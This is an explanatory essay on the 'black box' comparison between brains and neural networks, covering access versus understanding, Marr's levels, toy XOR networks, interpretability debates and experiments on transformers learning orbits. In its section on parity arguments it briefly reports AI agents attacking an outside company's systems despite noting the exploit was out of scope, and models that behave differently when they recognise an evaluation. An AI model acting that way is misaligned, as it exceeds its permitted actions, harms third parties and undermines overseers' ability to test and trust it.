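# Brains, neural networks and the black box argument: what is known about how each works

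## What it means to call a brain or a neural network a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot access or cannot understand. The phrase comes from engineering. Journalists, philosophers and software developers now use it for artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because even the companies that build these programs cannot fully explain why they produce a given output. A common reply is that the human brain is a black box too. Some people conclude from this that AI deserves the trust people extend to each other, and others that AI resembles a brain, that no machine can match a brain, or that neuroscience faces a nearly hopeless task.

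### Neurons, units and training

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells. When the combined input is strong enough, it fires a spike, a pulse of electricity lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike runs down the cell's output fiber to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron makes another more or less likely to fire. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on learning methods underlies today's AI, gives a shorter description in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. He says that a neuron gives a strength to each incoming "ping" and goes ping itself if it gets enough input, and that this is all anyone needs to know about how the brain works.

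The science writer John Horgan pointed out in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that most brain simulations assume the neuron is the basic part and the spike the basic carrier of information, although the brain may also process information at higher and lower levels. Even at the level of neurons, the scale is daunting. Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of Hinton, which Scanlan annotated for Nieman Storyboard, puts the human brain at about eighty billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion connections, which constantly strengthen and fade.

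An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this arrangement and drops most of the biology. Its units are small calculations in software. A unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 0.5 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −1 and the activation is zero. These units are arranged in layers, and the activations from one layer become inputs to another. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Hinton said the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections.

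Nobody sets a trillion weights by hand. They start out random, as the Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), and training adjusts them, usually by gradient descent. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error L in the output, and works out for every weight how much L would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

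w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. If increasing a weight by 0.001 raises the error by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with η at 0.01 the weight goes down by 0.02. Developers repeat this over an enormous number of examples and then usually freeze the weights. After that, only the activations change from one input to the next.

A language model is a large network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. They usually then train it to follow instructions and solve tasks.

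A good deal about brains and neural networks is clear even without an explanation of how either works, including some of their differences. Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) calls most artificial networks "decidedly un-brainlike", partly because they learn through mathematical tricks that living tissue could hardly carry out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) stresses another difference, the great diversity of cells in a real brain.

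### No access, or no understanding

In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked a university audience which groups of people fully understand how modern AI works. His answer slide read, "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" James Henry, an amateur AI researcher in the audience, objected in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that this treats two claims as one, that nobody can look inside an AI and that nobody yet fully understands what is in there.

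The claims come apart in both directions. The owner of a pocket calculator with a glued case has no access to the inside, but any engineer could explain how it adds. Someone with a language model's weights on a hard drive can read every number in it and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer. Understanding also has parts. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions two things that computer scientists struggle to explain: why an AI application produces certain outputs for a given input, and why some models do so well on data they have never met. A good answer to either could leave the other open. (David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what a system computes from the procedure and the physical parts, allow a finer division.)

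Four familiar systems land in different places on these two scales.

| System | Access to the inside | Understanding of the inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A living human brain | Partial, mostly indirect | Partial |
| A language model behind a company's interface | None for the user, full for the company | For the user, guesses from behavior and published research |
| A language model whose weights one holds | Complete | Partial, and experts dispute how far it goes |
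| An ordinary program with its source code | Complete | Good, though large programs still surprise their authors |

The brain presents both problems. At the same university event, Henry met a neuroscientist whose laboratory uses 64-channel EEG, with electrodes on the scalp, to record the brain's electrical response while people read sentences with and without grammatical errors. The researchers average over many trials to get a usable signal. When they dropped the comprehension questions and let people just read, the signal disappeared. As for understanding, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked twelve leading neuroscientists whether anyone will ever truly understand the brain. Most suggested that a complete understanding may stay out of reach, which is compatible with knowing a great deal about the brain.

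A chatbot on a website is a black box in the access sense to the person typing. Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* notes that academics who want to know how models produce their outputs have particular trouble with ChatGPT, which its maker, OpenAI, keeps closed. OpenAI's own staff can inspect the same model. In this sense, "black box" describes a person's access to a system, so the same system can be a black box to one person and not to another.

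Having the weights solves the access problem. Henry can read a model's internal state layer by layer, and he can switch off a pattern of activity and watch what the model then does, which neuroscientists cannot easily do as cleanly. The understanding problem remains, and researchers disagree about its size. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported in October that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish the view that networks are tangled, now says that most of their neurons (units, in the vocabulary above) are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this.

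An ordinary program differs from all of these because people wrote it line by line, each line for a purpose. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026 that developers of AI models are much less able to design specific behaviors than people who write traditional software are. "Instead, you're sort of growing it," he said.

The Axios article is a fair sample of how people in the industry talk now, and of how easily different meanings of "not understanding AI" get confused. Its reporters write that the companies cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it, and they support this by quoting Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." But Altman is talking about AI's effects on the world, and a person could fail to understand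 those while knowing exactly how the machine works. A few paragraphs later, Google DeepMind describes its tools for interpretability, the research that tries to explain a trained network from its internal activity and weights, as "a microscope" for looking inside models. That description implies that developers have access to the internals. When developers in 2026 admit that they do not understand their models, they nearly always mean that they can examine the internals but cannot explain how they work.

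### Four arguments

The best-known use of the comparison came from Altman in Geneva on 30 May 2024. He was speaking by video link with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, and had just conceded that OpenAI had not solved interpretability. Thompson asked whether that was not a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. In the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman answers that nobody understands Thompson's brain at a "neuron-by-neuron level" either, and yet people know that he can follow some rules and can ask him why he thinks something. The behavior of AI systems, he went on, is "extremely well characterized". Spelled out, this is the parity argument:

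- Nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron.
- People trust one another all the same, going by conduct and by the reasons others give.
- The conduct of AI models is well characterized too.
- So a lack of inner understanding is no reason, by itself, to withhold trust from AI models.

Later in the same conversation, Altman called it a mistake to assume that AI systems think like humans, and said he tries to regard them as "an alien intelligence", so he was not claiming that models and brains are alike. A newspaper report of the exchange was headlined *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024), but at Harvard he said that people can understand these systems "in important ways", and doubted only that a full understanding was feasible.

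The likeness argument does claim a resemblance:

- Nobody can explain how the brain produces thought.
- Nobody can explain how a large network produces its outputs.
- So the two are alike in something that matters, or at least nobody is in a position to say that they differ.

The neuroscientist Aaron Andalman (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Cognitiv, comes close to a pure case of the argument in *CEOs*, a commentary for *Fortune*. He writes that the lack of a full understanding of AI might be one of its "most brain-like features", and that the parallel is "a signature of complex intelligence systems". The article that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted takes a similar step. Its author calls most networks un-brainlike, but finds that brains and AI models still share "something fundamental", namely that researchers do not understand why they work so well. People sometimes cite Hinton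 in support of this argument too, because he told CBS that once a network gets really complicated, nobody knows what is going on in it "any more than we know what's going on in your brain". He was comparing how little we understand each. He gives a separate reason for believing that chatbots understand what they read, which is that nobody could predict the next word really accurately without understanding the sentence.

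From the same first premise other writers reach the opposite conclusion. This is the denial argument:

- Nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence.
- Nobody can build what nobody understands.
- So no machine does what the brain does, or will do so soon.

The second premise usually goes unstated. In *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, Eric Sammons (2026) says AI experts are wrong to expect a machine with the full range of human abilities, because they "have no idea what intelligence actually is". He grants that AI is astonishing within a narrow part of intelligence, and cites its refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for almost a century. A month after his piece was published, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence.

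Horgan's older version is more careful. He wrote that neuroscientists cannot mimic brains because they do not know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out. This is a sound point about copying, since someone who copies a machine part by part has to know which parts matter. But the developers of language models did not copy a brain. Hinton told CBS that he and his colleagues had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution, and that the algorithm then produced networks whose workings nobody really understands. Evolution also produced brains without anyone understanding how they work. Every working language model is therefore a counterexample to the premise that people can build only what they understand.

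People sometimes use the same label for a much stronger claim. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that no one can model such systems in a way that runs on a computer. Their argument rests on a claimed fact about complex systems rather than on ignorance of the brain, so discoveries about the brain would not automatically refute it. But it also needs the premise that engineers can build such an AI only by emulating the kind of system that produces human intelligence. *Your Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts this premise first in a condensed version of the argument. The premise repeats Horgan's point about copying but applies it to machines that nobody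 made by copying.

The transfer argument extends from artificial networks to brains. In the essay *Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. Consciousness is why*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2024) writes that even small artificial networks are mathematical black boxes, and that their builders do not know how to control them, why they work or what they can really do. He asks why anyone should expect the brain to be easier to understand when it has more connections and is messier. He calls this the hardest question in his field.

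- Small artificial networks resist explanation, although researchers have perfect access to them.
- The brain is larger and messier, and researchers have poor access to it.
- So the brain probably resists explanation even more.

People still make this argument. *Impossibility of neuroscience and illusion of resolution* (2026) describes access to an artificial network as "God mode", in which every parameter and activation is visible and there is no biological noise. It asks why examining a wet, noisy brain more closely should yield answers that God mode has not.

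Not knowing how a language model works gives us no reason to believe it is conscious. Some arguments about chatbots conclude that a model may be conscious because nobody knows how it works. That conclusion is true if "may" means only that nobody has ruled consciousness out, but ignorance of the mechanism just takes away one way of ruling it out. People who study the question seriously start from something they do know. Henry describes an essay by the consciousness researcher William Marshall and three co-authors, who work from a system's causal structure and note that for an AI system this structure follows directly from its architecture and update rules.

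### Two sealed boxes

Suppose that two sealed boxes each have a keypad and a display, and each displays the sum of any two single-digit numbers typed into it. Both might contain the same adding chip, or one might contain the chip and the other a printed table of a hundred sums with a mechanism that looks up the right cell. Both boxes are unexplained in either case, so the fact that they are unexplained cannot show whether they work alike.

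Our ignorance of how brains and neural networks work gives slight support to the argument that they work alike. If they share a mechanism, an explanation of one would also explain the other. Let p be the chance that a mechanism of roughly this complexity is still unexplained today. Both are then unexplained with probability p if they share a mechanism, and with probability p² if they have separate mechanisms and the chances are independent. The fact that both are unexplained therefore raises the odds of a shared mechanism by a factor of 1/p. If p is 0.9, the factor is 1.11, which raises a 50 percent probability to about 53 percent. For very complicated mechanisms, p is close to 1 and the effect nearly disappears. Economies and immune systems also lack a full explanation, and few people infer from this that they work like brains.

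The fallback version, that nobody can say the boxes differ, also fails, because an observer can learn a lot about a sealed box without explaining how it works. She can time its answers, weigh it, measure the current it draws, and note which sums it gets wrong. If box A takes longer to add 9 + 8 than 1 + 1, and box B takes the same time for every sum, the boxes differ in some respect, whatever is inside. Brains and networks are far from fully sealed, and the contrasts in cells, signals and learning listed earlier can likewise be observed without a full explanation of either. When a language model's activations help to predict recordings from a human brain, that is some evidence of resemblance, because the prediction could have failed.

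The example of the two boxes also refutes the denial argument. Box B does sums whether or not anyone understands box A, and people can test whether box B can do what box A does by typing numbers into both and comparing the answers.

### What is left of parity and transfer

The differences between brains and neural networks do not defeat the parity argument, because it is about standards of trust. It holds that people who accept conduct and stated reasons as grounds for trusting humans should explain why they refuse the same grounds for AI. Philosophers have long debated whether people and machines should meet equal standards of transparency. But even someone who accepts an equal standard still has to show that AI meets it, so the argument depends on Altman's premise that the behavior of these systems is well characterized. Whether that premise holds depends on how well behavior in tests predicts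 behavior elsewhere.

People judging other people can rely on long experience of human behavior and on being built alike. Altman's own description of AI as an alien intelligence rules out the second basis for judging AI. Events since 2024 have also weakened the premise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope and continued anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models is "starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. More testing may not be enough because, according to Shoshany's slides, a model that recognizes an evaluation can behave differently when nobody is watching. People do this too,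 which is why banks audit their staff as well as interviewing them. These points don't refute parity as a principle, but in 2026 it gives less reassurance than Altman drew from it in Geneva.

Transfer is a respectable inductive argument. If investigators have failed to understand a small, clean and fully visible system, they can reasonably expect trouble with a large, messy one of the same type that they can barely see. The brain's constant rebuilding strengthens this expectation. Hoel cites a finding that about 7 percent of synaptic boutons, the contact points between neurons, turn over every week in the visual cortex of macaques, whereas a neural network's weights stay fixed after training.

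The argument's strength depends on why networks have been hard to explain. Hoel thinks the reasons are mathematical and come with size and dense interconnection, in which case they apply even more to the brain. Henry would attribute more of the difficulty to the field's youth. He dates the study of language models to 2017 at the earliest and considers "not fully understood" normal for a young field. If he is right, networks should become easier to explain as methods improve, and the forecast for the brain should become less pessimistic. Cammarata's claim that most units are already readable would directly weaken the first premise if it holds up against Nanda's objections.

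Hoel also argues that if neuroscience had made fundamental progress since 2000, interpretability researchers would be borrowing its techniques. Yet what he considered the best recent interpretability paper, from Anthropic, cited 75 works, only one of which resembled a traditional neuroscience paper. This is weak evidence, because researchers often overlook useful work in neighboring fields, and methods designed for poor access to a system may be unnecessary when access is perfect. Better evidence would show whether networks get harder to explain as they grow, and whether the methods of neuroscience give the right answer when applied to a system that people already understand.

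## What counts as knowing how a learning system works

Two people can disagree about whether anyone knows how a program works because they are asking different questions about it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three such questions, which researchers now call levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system computes. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and what steps it takes to get from input to output. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

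The levels are easy to tell apart in an older, hand-written chess program. At the computational level, it takes a position and returns a good move. At the algorithmic level, it might first check a stored list of openings. If the position isn't on the list, it tries sequences of up to three moves and scores the resulting positions, counting a knight as three points and a rook as five. At the implementation level, it is code running on a chip.

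An opponent who wants to win needs the middle level. If she knows that the program looks three moves ahead, she can prepare a threat that takes four. If she knows that it only recalls stored positions, she can play a few unusual moves early and wait for it to blunder. Knowing that the program plays chess doesn't help her, and studying the chip wouldn't help much either. She can learn some of what she needs without opening the program, since a few dozen games would give her a fair estimate of how far it looks ahead.

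When developers train a neural network to play chess, they choose the rule each unit follows, how the units connect and the measure of success. Training determines how the network picks its moves, such as whether it relies on recall or looks ahead, so even the developers have to investigate the trained network to find out.

### Two networks with the same behavior

Someone can know a network's behavior and parts without knowing what procedure it follows, as a very small example shows. The task is "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. Both networks below consist of three threshold units, which fire (output 1) if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and output 0 otherwise. In each network, two units, h₁ and h₂, receive the inputs x₁ and x₂ and pass their results to an output unit.

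- Network A: h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.
- Network B: h₁ fires if x₁ − x₂ > 0.5, h₂ fires if x₂ − x₁ > 0.5, and the output unit fires if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | A: h₁ | A: h₂ | A: output | B: h₁ | B: h₂ | B: output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
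| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks produce identical outputs, and every unit in both follows the same kind of rule, but they compute the result differently. Network A counts the active inputs. Its h₁ fires when at least one input is on, its h₂ fires when both are on, and the output unit fires when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. In network B, which compares the inputs, h₁ fires when only the first input is on, h₂ fires when only the second is on, and the output unit fires when either of them does. The networks also discard different information. In A, h₁ and h₂ have the same values whichever single input is on, so the output cannot depend on which one it is. In B, they have the same values when both inputs are on as when both are off.

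This matters because two networks that agree on every case in the original table can disagree when someone alters them or gives them a new input. If someone silences h₂ by holding it at 0, network A outputs 1 when both inputs are on, so it computes ordinary "or", while network B responds only when the first input is on alone. With both networks intact, an input outside the original task, x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, also separates them. In A the sum is 2, so both h₁ and h₂ fire and the output is 0. In B only h₁ fires, and the output is 1.

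Each network has six weights and three thresholds, and a patient reader can work out its procedure from those nine numbers. The weights of a large network determine its procedure just as completely, but nobody can work it out from a billion of them in the same way.

### Recipe and result

A network can also be described by the instructions for producing it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects in pictures. Those lines specify the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and the developers add the data. Students learn to understand such code in an ordinary university course. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone with the file of weights can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording report that neither they nor anyone they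 know feels that they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

They explain that the training recipe is compact but the trained network is not. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three simple rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go, despite centuries of instructional books, and however many rules a player has learned, learning more would still improve their play a lot. They report that researchers could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the smaller networks were no easier for a person to read.

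Most of the complexity in a model of a learning system comes from the world. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. An adult knows that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no one could derive these facts from a general principle. A system that recognizes thousands of kinds of objects has to store a great many such facts. The model is simple when the task is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, which Lillicrap and Kording mention and which scientists can describe well.

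Lillicrap and Kording then conjecture that, because the brain also learns by changing its connections, the rules of its development and learning may be far easier to understand than the connections that result. They estimate that human DNA has about 20,000 genes and holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, many of them redundant. The brain has at least a hundred trillion connections, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections and can only contain instructions for growing a brain that then learns. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask less about how the brain works and more about how it learns to work.

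The arithmetic supports the division between recipe and result, but it does not show that the brain's recipe is simple. Six billion bits is far more than 100 lines of code, and even a short set of growth rules can be very hard to work out from the organ it produces. We also know more about the recipes for neural networks than about the brain's, because people wrote them and can read them, while researchers have to reconstruct the brain's learning rules from experiments.

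A recipe also does not determine which procedure training produces. Networks A and B have the same layout and task, and training could produce either one, depending on the random starting weights. Someone who knew only the recipe would not know what happens when h₂ becomes inactive.

### The dispute over whether anyone understands networks

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the idea that networks are mysterious. "Mysterianism" is the philosophical view that humans cannot understand the human mind, and they consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend this view to machines that people made. They write that we know the networks' structure because engineers designed and built them, and that we also know what the networks are for and what mathematical function they have to approximate, from inputs to target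 outputs. In their view, talk of black boxes mainly helps companies to sell AI.

In Marr's terms, that is knowledge of the top and bottom levels. Researchers who say that nobody understands language models usually accept that we have this knowledge. They mean that nobody understands the level in between, where the XOR networks differ. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether knowledge of the top and bottom levels is enough, and Guest and colleagues give three serious arguments that it is.

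One starts from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a measurement x into a probability:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

If x is the number of hours a student has revised and p is the chance of passing, then μ is the number of hours at which that chance is one half, and s sets how gradually the chance rises around that point. Statisticians understand this method well. A unit in a network does much the same calculation, and Guest and colleagues ask what is supposed to change when there are hundreds or thousands of units.

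Connecting units changes what a system can compute. A single threshold unit that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t cannot compute XOR, whatever its weights and threshold. To do so, it would have to stay silent when both inputs are 0, so t could not be negative. It would also have to fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ would each have to be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the unit would wrongly fire when both inputs are 1. Logistic regression on the same two inputs has the same limit, because its probability passes one half exactly where a weighted sum passes a threshold. Three connected units can compute XOR in at least two ways, and fully understanding one unit does not reveal which way a given network uses.

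Mathematicians have proved that a network with enough units in one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as anyone likes. If the network also runs in a loop and has enough memory, it can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Knowing that a system is a neural network is therefore about as informative about its procedure as knowing that it is a computer program.

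This result, known as universality, also bears on the preprint's factual claim that networks are souped-up statistical models and can deliver nothing except correlations. That claim does not follow from the simplicity of the units. But universality concerns what some network could do with suitable weights, and it doesn't show that training ever finds those weights. A particular network may well have learned only shallow correlations, and somebody has to examine it to find out.

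Guest and colleagues also compare networks to databases. They argue that people fail to understand the data inside a network, which it holds in compressed form, and that nobody calls a database a mystery because its owner hasn't read every record. According to *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, the change over the years has been in the amount of data, which grew from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in ImageNet in 2018 and practically everything on the internet by 2025. Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example gives this view some support. If a trained network contains mostly miscellaneous facts, there may be no neat theory of its contents to find, just as there is none for an encyclopedia.

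But an ordinary database keeps its records separate from the query program, and people wrote the query program. In a network, training produces both the stored content and the means of retrieving it. Compression also requires a procedure. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. It can be shrunk by dropping some entries and guessing them from their neighbors, or by replacing the table with a rule for addition, which takes up a few lines and also works for numbers in the millions. Both versions "contain the data", but they will behave very differently on 4,512 + 7,046. The database comparison leaves open which kind of compression a network has found, which is what people who study the middle level are trying to learn.

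The best of the three arguments, to my reader's likely surprise, involves a toy.

People can understand a system without being able to predict its behavior. A double pendulum, for example, is one swinging rod hung from the end of another. Its equations fit on a line or two, but its motion is chaotic, so no one can forecast it for long. Physicists still say they understand it. Guest and colleagues use this example to argue that all computational systems will behave in ways people can't predict or control, and that experts still understand them.

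Researchers have a short account of how the pendulum moves but cannot forecast its motion, so the fact that a chatbot surprised its makers does not by itself show that they don't understand it. The usual complaint about networks is nearly the reverse. A computer can reproduce a network's output by running it with the same weights, input and any random numbers involved, but researchers lack an account of the output that is shorter than the run.

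Gases are a better parallel. Physicists knew how two particles collide long before they could explain temperature and pressure. Statistical mechanics explained both, and so added understanding without changing the rule for a single collision. Lillicrap and Kording warn against expecting the same success with brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of past events, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units of a trained network are not interchangeable either, so the parallel shows that a middle-level theory can be worth having, but not that one exists for brains or networks.

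Part of the dispute is about the word "understanding", which Guest and colleagues observe is not a technical term here. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* says that we know how language models work, since they associate words in a vast mathematical space, but adds that how they infer specific correlations from their training data remains opaque. Another writer could describe the same state of knowledge by saying that nobody knows how they work. The word "built" is also ambiguous. Engineers built the layout and the training code, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the trained networks as grown. A trained network is thus only partly engineered. This matters because Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that reverse engineering takes a different path when its object is engineered.

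The remaining questions are factual ones about whether trained networks contain procedures that go beyond stored correlations, and whether knowing those procedures lets people predict and correct things they otherwise couldn't. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that inspecting a model's objective, architecture or parameters will not reveal how it manages difficult tasks. They recommend intervening on the model's parts, and note that neuroscientists also study a black box and still look for mechanisms.

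Lillicrap and Kording described the problem three years before ChatGPT existed, which counts against the charge of salesmanship. Financial interests have also favored denying the problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem. Neel Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later conceded that it was.

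### Five tests of understanding

A person who understands a system should be able to do five things, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most.

- Predict what the system will do with an input it has not met before.
- Predict what it will do after an intervention, such as silencing one of its parts.
- Repair it, by finding the source of a fault and removing it without breaking anything else.
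- Design one, by setting the parts directly to do the task, with no training.
- Compress its working into a principle, much shorter than the system itself, from which the behavior follows.

Anyone who has followed the XOR example passes all five tests for network A. They can use the principle "at least one, but not both" to set the thresholds and predict what will happen without h₂. For large networks, a person can pass some of the tests and fail others. Developers can predict much of a language model's behavior from experience, but they can't write its weights by hand. Lillicrap and Kording use a measure of success close to the design test. They say that with a good intermediate language, programmers could directly write a network that recognizes images, without a learning procedure.

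The order is only rough, because people sometimes manage a repair without much of a theory. The laboratory Transluce examined why Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Its researchers had collected examples of the text that most strongly activated each position in the network, and had another AI summarize the examples in English. On this question, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates in general, and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. This passes the intervention test and, for one fault, the repair test, but it brings researchers no closer to being able to design a language model.

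The Transluce story comes from the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares set a much stricter standard for understanding AI, based on Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have stated the entire meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Knowing only that "this activation has something to do with dates" would not count. They judge that AI research has achieved less than a thousandth of this understanding, though they say they did not calculate the figure.

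Deep Blue is a fair standard for a machine whose safety depends on knowing every part, but it gives odd results as a definition of understanding. Deep Blue's engineers had a complete account of its parts and still had to run it to learn its move in a hard position, so they would have done better on the design test than on prediction. And no neuroscientist can state the entire meaning of any neuron's activity, so by this standard the brain would count as almost entirely unknown, as would most of biology. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that conclusion about biology. They say that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs. That may be true, but the comparison requires a way to measure degrees of understanding, which they don't supply.

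Their argument about levels of explanation is stronger. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about the gears. An answer about quantum fields misses the question, even though the physics is true and in a sense complete. Similarly, someone can know all of a network's arithmetic and still have no explanation at the level that corresponds to the gears.

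### Accurate orbits and no law of gravity

Kepler's and Newton's work on planetary motion illustrates the gap between passing the first test and passing the last. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses and also applies to things Kepler never considered. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that can predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's law.

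Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. It predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems that were not in its training data, scoring above 0.9999 on R², a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

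Then they trained it a little further on a related task. The force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers gave the network 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. A system that had already been using Newton's law should predict these well, but the network did poorly. They then trained it on force strengths across 10,000 solar systems and used a formula-searching program to see what law its answers implied. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

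A parallel experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn roughly as much as their training task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the moves of many games and then had it reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had the same legal next moves as the real one.

These experiments measure how a network learns something new, so they could miss useful information that the network contains but further training doesn't use. They also don't show whether the failure comes from transformers in general or from how this one was set up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so at the start of training the codes for neighboring points were no more alike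 than the codes for distant ones. The trained network had only partly learned which bins were next to each other, and without reliable distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simplified orbits. They supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added a little noise to the past positions, which taught the networks to recover from their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. They also examined the networks with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of activations matches a given quantity.

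| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the network's activations encoded the force almost exactly, as in Newton's method, which calculates the next position from the present one and the one before it. With 100, they encoded the dimensions of the ellipse, as if the network fitted a curve to the past positions and continued it. This is the XOR example on a larger scale, since both kinds of network predicted orbits, but one setting in the recipe changed what they represented. The result also counts against the claim that networks can only store correlations, though a probe shows only that the information is present, and the researchers had to know what to look for.

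Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-fitting network as a curve-fitter that in effect memorizes its training data. That description seems too dismissive, because an ellipse compresses a whole orbit into a few numbers and extends to orbits nobody has observed. Kepler's ellipse is a principle, though it applies to fewer cases than Newton's. Someone who knew which of the two a network relied on would know where to expect it to fail.

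### Whether better prediction costs understanding

Neuroscientists also face this problem when they use artificial networks to model the brain. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that these models predict the activity of neurons far better than the earlier hand-written ones, but give the scientists who use them less understanding.

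Her test of understanding comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. An oracle that always predicted correctly but gave no hint of how it did so would fail, however useful it was. This is close to the compression test above, except that intelligibility also depends on scientists' skills and background, so the same model may be opaque to one generation and clear to the next.

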